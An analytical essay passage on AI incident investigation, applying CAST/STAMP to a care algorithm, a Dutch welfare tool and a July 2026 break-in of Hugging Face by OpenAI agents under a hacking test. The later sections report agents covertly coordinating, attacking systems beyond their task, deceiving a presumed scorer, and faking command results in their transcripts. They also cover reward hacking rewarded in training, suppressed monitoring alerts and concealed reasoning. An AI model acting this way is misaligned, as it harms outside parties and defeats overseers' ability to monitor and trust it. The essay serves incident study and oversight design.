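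The survey also cannot show how common each kind of loss is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the stages at which incidents drop out before reaching a public database. A fatal self-driving car crash is very likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be, because the harm is spread thinly, no victim can afford to sue and no journalist hears of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

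### What public reports leave out

The entries contain little about organizations, which is a bigger problem for CAST. The AI Incident Database's entry for the care algorithm, *Incident 124*, links to seven press articles and does not name the hospital. It dates the incident to 24 October 2019, when the study appeared, although the patients' records went back to 2013. A machine-generated classification lists "AI" as the main cause, but people chose to predict cost and approved the model.

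The database's editors, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), acknowledge these limits in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. They write that uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable when the evidence comes from public reports by third parties. They also find it hard to date harms that build up gradually, or to record harms spread over thousands of people when no single person can see them. The care algorithm's harms fit both descriptions, and the case would probably have stayed out of the database if a research team had not obtained the data.

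In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from a database inspired by aviation. The database has no equivalent of the specialist investigators who produce aviation's records. Its editors have tried to fill the gap by collecting public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents had one. Richards and colleagues mention the Uber crash as an exception to the general lack of detail. Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk behind it because official investigators had published what they learned about the company.

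An analyst with only press reports can draw a plausible control structure and list feedback that seems to be missing. But press reports rarely reveal whether a manager received a warning, who overruled it, or what a purchasing committee thought it was buying. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that the main incident databases also lack system details and activity logs, which matter even more for AI agents. This makes the databases more useful for choosing cases for CAST than for explaining them. For example, an analyst could use them to classify a chatbot's offensive remarks as "distributional bias", but not to establish whether the company's instructions to the people rating its answers had caused the remarks.

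### Whether STAMP fits learned behavior

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers focus too much on testing and improving components and too little on the organizations and systems around them. The AUC in their title is a common measure of how well a model's predictions separate two groups. They think STAMP is promising but ask whether it needs to change for AI systems, whose developers often specify behavior through examples instead of written rules.

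Some of STAMP carries over. A hospital doesn't need to know how the software works to state that patients with equal needs should have equal access to the program. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly argues that researchers still have trouble interpreting what happens inside the most advanced models, but that hazards can also arise from events and interactions in the system around the model.

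It is hard for an analyst to determine what a learned controller's process model was. An engineer can look up which signal makes a safety device close a valve, but a trained model has no list of rules to consult. The analyst has to infer what it responds to by testing it, and may never test the situation that matters. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to control systems trained by trial and error, says the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need to be reinterpreted for trained neural networks.

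Trained models also need different remedies. Adding one rule would have fixed the English reactor's software, but engineers usually can't edit a single rule in a trained model. They can change the training data or the target, or add a separate check on the model's output, and must then test whether the behavior has changed as intended. If they retrain the model regularly, last year's analysis may not describe the current controller.

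The care algorithm was a fairly easy test of whether STAMP applies, because its engineers had stated its target explicitly, the mistake was in that target, and researchers could compare its predictions with what later happened to patients. The case shows that CAST can help explain why organizations trained and trusted the wrong model. It is much weaker evidence that CAST can explain why a model with a sensible target learns something unexpected from its data.

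Kroll and colleagues also ask whether translating social harms into the language of safety engineering leaves out too much. Walsh and Schulker's safety constraint, that the system must enroll high-risk patients, suggests that it may. The constraint does not mention race, so an algorithm that overlooked equal numbers of sick patients from each group would violate it just as badly. A program with limited places also cannot enroll everyone who needs it. The loss Walsh and Schulker named, death or injury, is an inference, because Obermeyer and colleagues measured how ill patients were but not what happened to those who were not enrolled. A constraint requiring equal scores for equally ill patients would have described the problem better and could have been checked.

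### A Dutch welfare tool

Asking people with different interests to help draw the control structure can bring in what engineers leave out. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried this in an unnamed Dutch city for Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for welfare benefits.

The city describes Avola in its public register of algorithms. The entry covers the data Avola uses, the laws it applies, the caseworker's discretion and the complaints procedure. The study's eight participants came from the city's staff, civil society groups and the city's ombudsmen, who mediate disputes between citizens and the city. The participants mapped the system and its oversight, and the researchers used the maps in an STPA.

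The analysis identified hazards that the researchers say they could not have seen from the register alone, including wrongly denying people benefits, letting the system's performance deteriorate, and leaving people unable to contest a wrong decision. A technical analysis can easily miss the last of these, because the software could be working normally while a claimant has no practical way to challenge its decision. A register can mention a complaints procedure without showing whether anyone manages to use it.

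The study does not settle the question about learned systems, because Avola applies rules that people wrote based on the law and that legal experts checked. The researchers also predicted hazards rather than investigating an accident. They did not include Avola's developers, and ombudsmen and civil society groups stood in for the claimants. Still, the study suggests that who takes part in an analysis can matter as much as the notation. Walsh and Schulker's control structure might have looked different if a patient the algorithm had passed over had helped draw it.

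### Mistaking the analysis for safety

An analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst has drawn. Kroll and colleagues' most serious warning is that the more detail an analysis contains, the greater the danger "that passing a STAMP analysis is taken for a safe system".

A STAMP analysis is a search for problems, so it has no pass mark. But a regulator or a customer can easily turn it into a required document, which gives the company a reason to produce it as cheaply as possible. Shell's Moerdijk site had plenty of safety documents when its reactor exploded. Kroll and colleagues worry that the same thing is happening with the documentation AI developers write about their models and data, since hardly anyone has studied whether it makes systems safer.

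Supporters of STPA acknowledge part of the problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that developers cannot be highly confident in a system's safety unless they look for hazards systematically. That seems right, but a systematic search does not by itself justify high confidence, because a team can follow every step and still leave the actuaries out of its analysis.

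This could happen with the care algorithm. Optum could adopt the improved target, record the recommendation as complete and still have 7,758 excess conditions in its own test data. A lack of complaints would not be reassuring, because patients with unfairly low scores have no way of knowing it. As Kroll and colleagues point out, the absence of observed problems does not prove that a safety measure works.

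A hospital could guard against this by checking that the analysis's assumptions still hold, as Leveson suggests. Each time it enrolls people, it could use its existing records to compare how ill Black and white patients with similar scores are. Someone would also need the authority to stop using the scores if the gap returned. Kroll and colleagues doubt that tests are of much use when managers can ignore the results, and a hospital that has already paid for the software and planned its staffing around it will be tempted to ignore them.

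## The 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards so the scores would reflect their full ability.

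In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from 11 to 13 July. They got into parts of the company's production systems and copied private code and data.

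Walsh and Schulker had little more than press reports for most of the incidents in their survey. Investigators of this incident had more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 long transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

### What each account examined

The most detailed account of the agents is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions they had agreed on with the company. They did not examine how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded.

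METR found that the agents had a false process model of the test. Their instructions said they would fail if they got the data by any route except the intended flaw. After reading the published paper about ExploitGym, agents wrote in their reasoning that a scorer would check their transcripts for other routes. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Within hours the agents could work out the hidden data another way, and they would have passed if they had submitted it. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent could not learn of the mistake that way.

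OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also examines the test's design and the models' training. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, which is more than the 22 percent that no model had solved. Agents may have passed some of the impossible tasks by cheating, since OpenAI did not check which route they took.

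OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. Cheating and serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents both became more common over the training runs that produced the research model.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. If METR is right, telling the agents truthfully how OpenAI would score them might have removed much of the motive, and hiding the solutions better would have removed less of it. But the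 classification received little checking, and most agents mentioned both aims, so the disagreement may be mainly about emphasis.

Hugging Face published a technical account of the intrusion. Adrien Carreira, one of its writers, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune (2026) concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking. METR's later evidence contradicts Fortune's conclusion, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. One agent refused to take part.

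OpenAI's report only partly covers the company's management. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same activity, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders replaced the service and fixed the weakness they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. At that time, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI reports these events but mostly does not explain them, and says it is reviewing its response processes separately.

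None of these accounts examines the regulators. The day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Fortune (2026) described a lack of clear rules on safeguards. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research group IAPS, recommends that governments regulate how companies use AI models internally. It also mentions media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

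### Questions for a CAST analysis

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a CAST or AcciMap analysis of the break-in. The closest published work, such as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, predicts hazards instead of explaining an incident. The table below uses facts from METR, OpenAI and Fortune to illustrate the questions an analyst using CAST would ask.

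| Level | What happened | Question CAST would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | None tried to alert a person, though a few considered it | Did they have a way to report a problem, and had training ever rewarded reporting? |
| Test designers | They gave agents impossible tasks | Did they know, and what did they expect an agent to do with one? |
| Trainers | They rewarded some cheating without noticing | What feedback did they have about how agents earned rewards? |
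| On-call staff | They advised on 27 June that the test could continue | What harm did they think was possible, and who could order a stop? |
| Response leaders | They did not grasp the importance of the messages before testing resumed | Why had the observations from May and June not reached them? |
| Regulators | They had no clear rules for safeguards | Who was supposed to oversee tests inside the company? |

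The question about the on-call staff probably matters most. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so responders may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. The operators at Moerdijk had a similar problem with alarms that sounded during every normal restart. Alternatively, the responders may have recognized the danger but lacked the authority to stop an expensive experiment. Better training would help in the first case and clearer authority in the second.

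OpenAI's remedies address both possibilities. It is writing rules on which behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and on who may halt a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules are specific enough to check compliance, but they will be hard to follow if alerts are frequent and each pause delays a large experiment.

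OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI now knows what to look for. An alert did reach staff on 27 June, and a faster one would not have helped if they had made the same decision again.

OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it had deliberately removed them to measure what the models could do. The test therefore relied heavily on isolation to contain agents trained to keep looking for ways around obstacles.

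### A framework for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published a year before the break-in, sorts the causes of such events into three groups. System factors come from how a developer built the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning method, the standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information available in a particular job. Cognitive errors occur when the agent fails to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

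In the July case, the rewards for cheating would be a system factor, the impossible tasks a contextual factor, and the mistake about the scorer a cognitive error. Some factors fit two categories. The framework's developers say that a reward, for example, is part of the system but also defines the task. They advise analysts to choose whichever category helps them find a remedy.

The framework draws on HFACS and treats an incident as a chain of causes, in which system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors. It therefore has some of the limits of the older methods. Neither the decision of 27 June nor the failure to tell the leaders about the agents' messages fits clearly into any of the three groups. An investigator could use the framework to examine the agents in detail and still need CAST or an AcciMap to examine the company.

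Its advice on evidence is more useful, because it links each possible cause to the records an investigator would need to test it. Developers should keep three kinds of record and make them available to investigators on request:

- **Activity logs** of what the agent received, wrote and did, including its reasoning.
- **System documentation and access**, so that investigators can find out how the developer built the agent and examine it themselves.
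- **Information about tools**, such as what each tool allowed the agent to do.

METR had most of the first kind and much less of the second. It could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems directly, though the company supplied more data when asked.

### Reasoning logs and interviews

CAST analysts usually interview people to find out what they believed. Hindsight cannot distort an agent's transcript as it can an interview, because the agent wrote the transcript before anyone knew the outcome. METR could hardly have discovered the mistake about the scorer without the transcripts, because from the outside the attack looked like ordinary theft.

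But an agent's written reasoning may not be what drives its behavior. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which developers penalized models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide it. A company that trains its models to write acceptable reasoning could therefore destroy evidence investigators need.

The agents had also tampered with some of the records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, that showed false results for commands the agents had run. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

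Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the text, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. People also sympathize with colleagues, but an investigator can check a 20-page interview by reading it, which was impractical with transcripts this long.

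An investigator cannot question an agent after its run has ended, and a new copy of the model would not remember the run. But the investigator can do better by repeating the situation with one thing changed, whereas no one can put the Moerdijk operators back in the control room with better instructions. For example, OpenAI could tell new agents that nobody will check how they got the data, and see whether they still try to attack other systems. If they did not, this would be good evidence that the false belief had mattered.

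In a related experiment, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software setup of its public coding product, and their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. The instructions and setup therefore matter a great deal, but the experiment does not show which of the agents' beliefs they changed.

Investigators can therefore form a hypothesis about an agent's process model from its transcript and test it by repeating the run. There is no comparable public record for the staff. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents and the data, and neither report gives the on-call responders' reasons. As at Moerdijk, the published evidence is most detailed for the lowest level of the control structure.

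### What the reporting rules miss

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews how regulators and independent groups define, monitor and report AI incidents. It describes the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap. It also calls for companies to preserve organizational records, such as which risks they had accepted, who oversaw the system, and how staff could escalate a problem. A CAST analyst would need these records to answer the questions about 27 June.

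Legal definitions of incidents are also inconsistent. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's law covers some events before harm occurs, but most of its categories would not fit this case. One covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was physically hurt. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking, not deception, so it is unclear whether that exclusion applies.

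The earlier warnings would be even harder to fit. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The overloaded service on 4 July was a near miss. Other companies might have learned of it through an industry-wide system, but OpenAI already knew about it and still resumed testing three days later.

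The review's section on monitoring covers only systems that companies have deployed, but the break-in happened during internal testing with a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A reporting system that starts at deployment would have missed everything before the attack reached another company.

### Learning and liability

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI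 replied that every major AI company faces the same problem.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "entirely foreseeable". A CAST analyst would ask what the responders could see on 27 June and why continuing seemed reasonable, while a court has to ask whether a responsible company should have known better. Both need evidence about the same decision, but an explanation that helps the analyst can be very damaging in court.

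This is the main argument for keeping the two apart. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and other companies may conclude that they should publish less. OpenAI's response also involved outside lawyers and experts retained to assist those lawyers, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to be careful about what such experts write. METR, one of the investigators, admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgment in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions.

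However, a company can limit a voluntary investigation. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could redact non-public information, and METR's questions did not cover management. A court can order a company to produce documents it would not volunteer, so the lawsuit may reveal more about the decision of 27 June than another voluntary investigation would, even if it also makes staff less willing to talk. The Dutch Safety Board avoids part of this dilemma because it is independent and does not determine guilt, but no comparable body investigated the break-in.

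Insurers have to decide how much each party should pay, but a CAST report does not assign shares. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that everyone should work from one record. They point out that developers build today's logs for debugging, so the logs do not prove who wrote an entry, the order of entries, or whether any are missing. Each party can therefore dispute them once money is at stake. In their system, designed for groups of AI agents and robots, each agent or human supervisor signs every message and cites the messages it acts on. The operator, supplier, insurer and regulator can all check the record, and none can secretly rewrite it.

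The system then reports four things separately: what duty each party had, whether the party broke it, whether that affected the outcome, and what harm resulted. It can therefore find that a party broke a duty without affecting the outcome. To determine what affected the outcome, it looks for the smallest set of actions or omissions that, if changed, would have prevented the harm. In the simplest cases, each member of a set of *n* gets a responsibility of 1/*n*.

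Suppose that any one of 700 agents could have completed the break-in alone, and that a supervisor could have stopped them all but did not. Preventing the break-in through the agents would require changing the behavior of all 700, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/700. The supervisor's failure to act has a degree of 1, because changing it alone would have prevented the break-in. These degrees need not add up to 1. The real agents built on one another's discoveries, which would make the calculation much harder.

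The supervisor matters more than any agent in this example, which seems to support a systemic explanation. But the system counts an omission only if the supervisor had a duty to act. If OpenAI had no rule requiring a stop on 27 June, the calculation would leave out the responders' decision, whereas an analyst using CAST would try to explain why the rule was missing.

Du and Chen's guarantee that an innocent party can be fully cleared also assumes that all communication passes through the recorded channel, but the OpenAI agents communicated through one they had improvised. Signatures would not solve the problem of false content either, because they only prove who wrote an entry.

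The case for a shared record is strongest for the agents' logs. Courts, insurers and safety investigators all need to know what the agents did, and agents do not face lawsuits, so they have no legal reason to withhold information. The case is much weaker for staff interviews, because a responder who expects a lawyer to read the transcript has good reason to say very little about why the test continued. The published accounts explain that part of the incident least.
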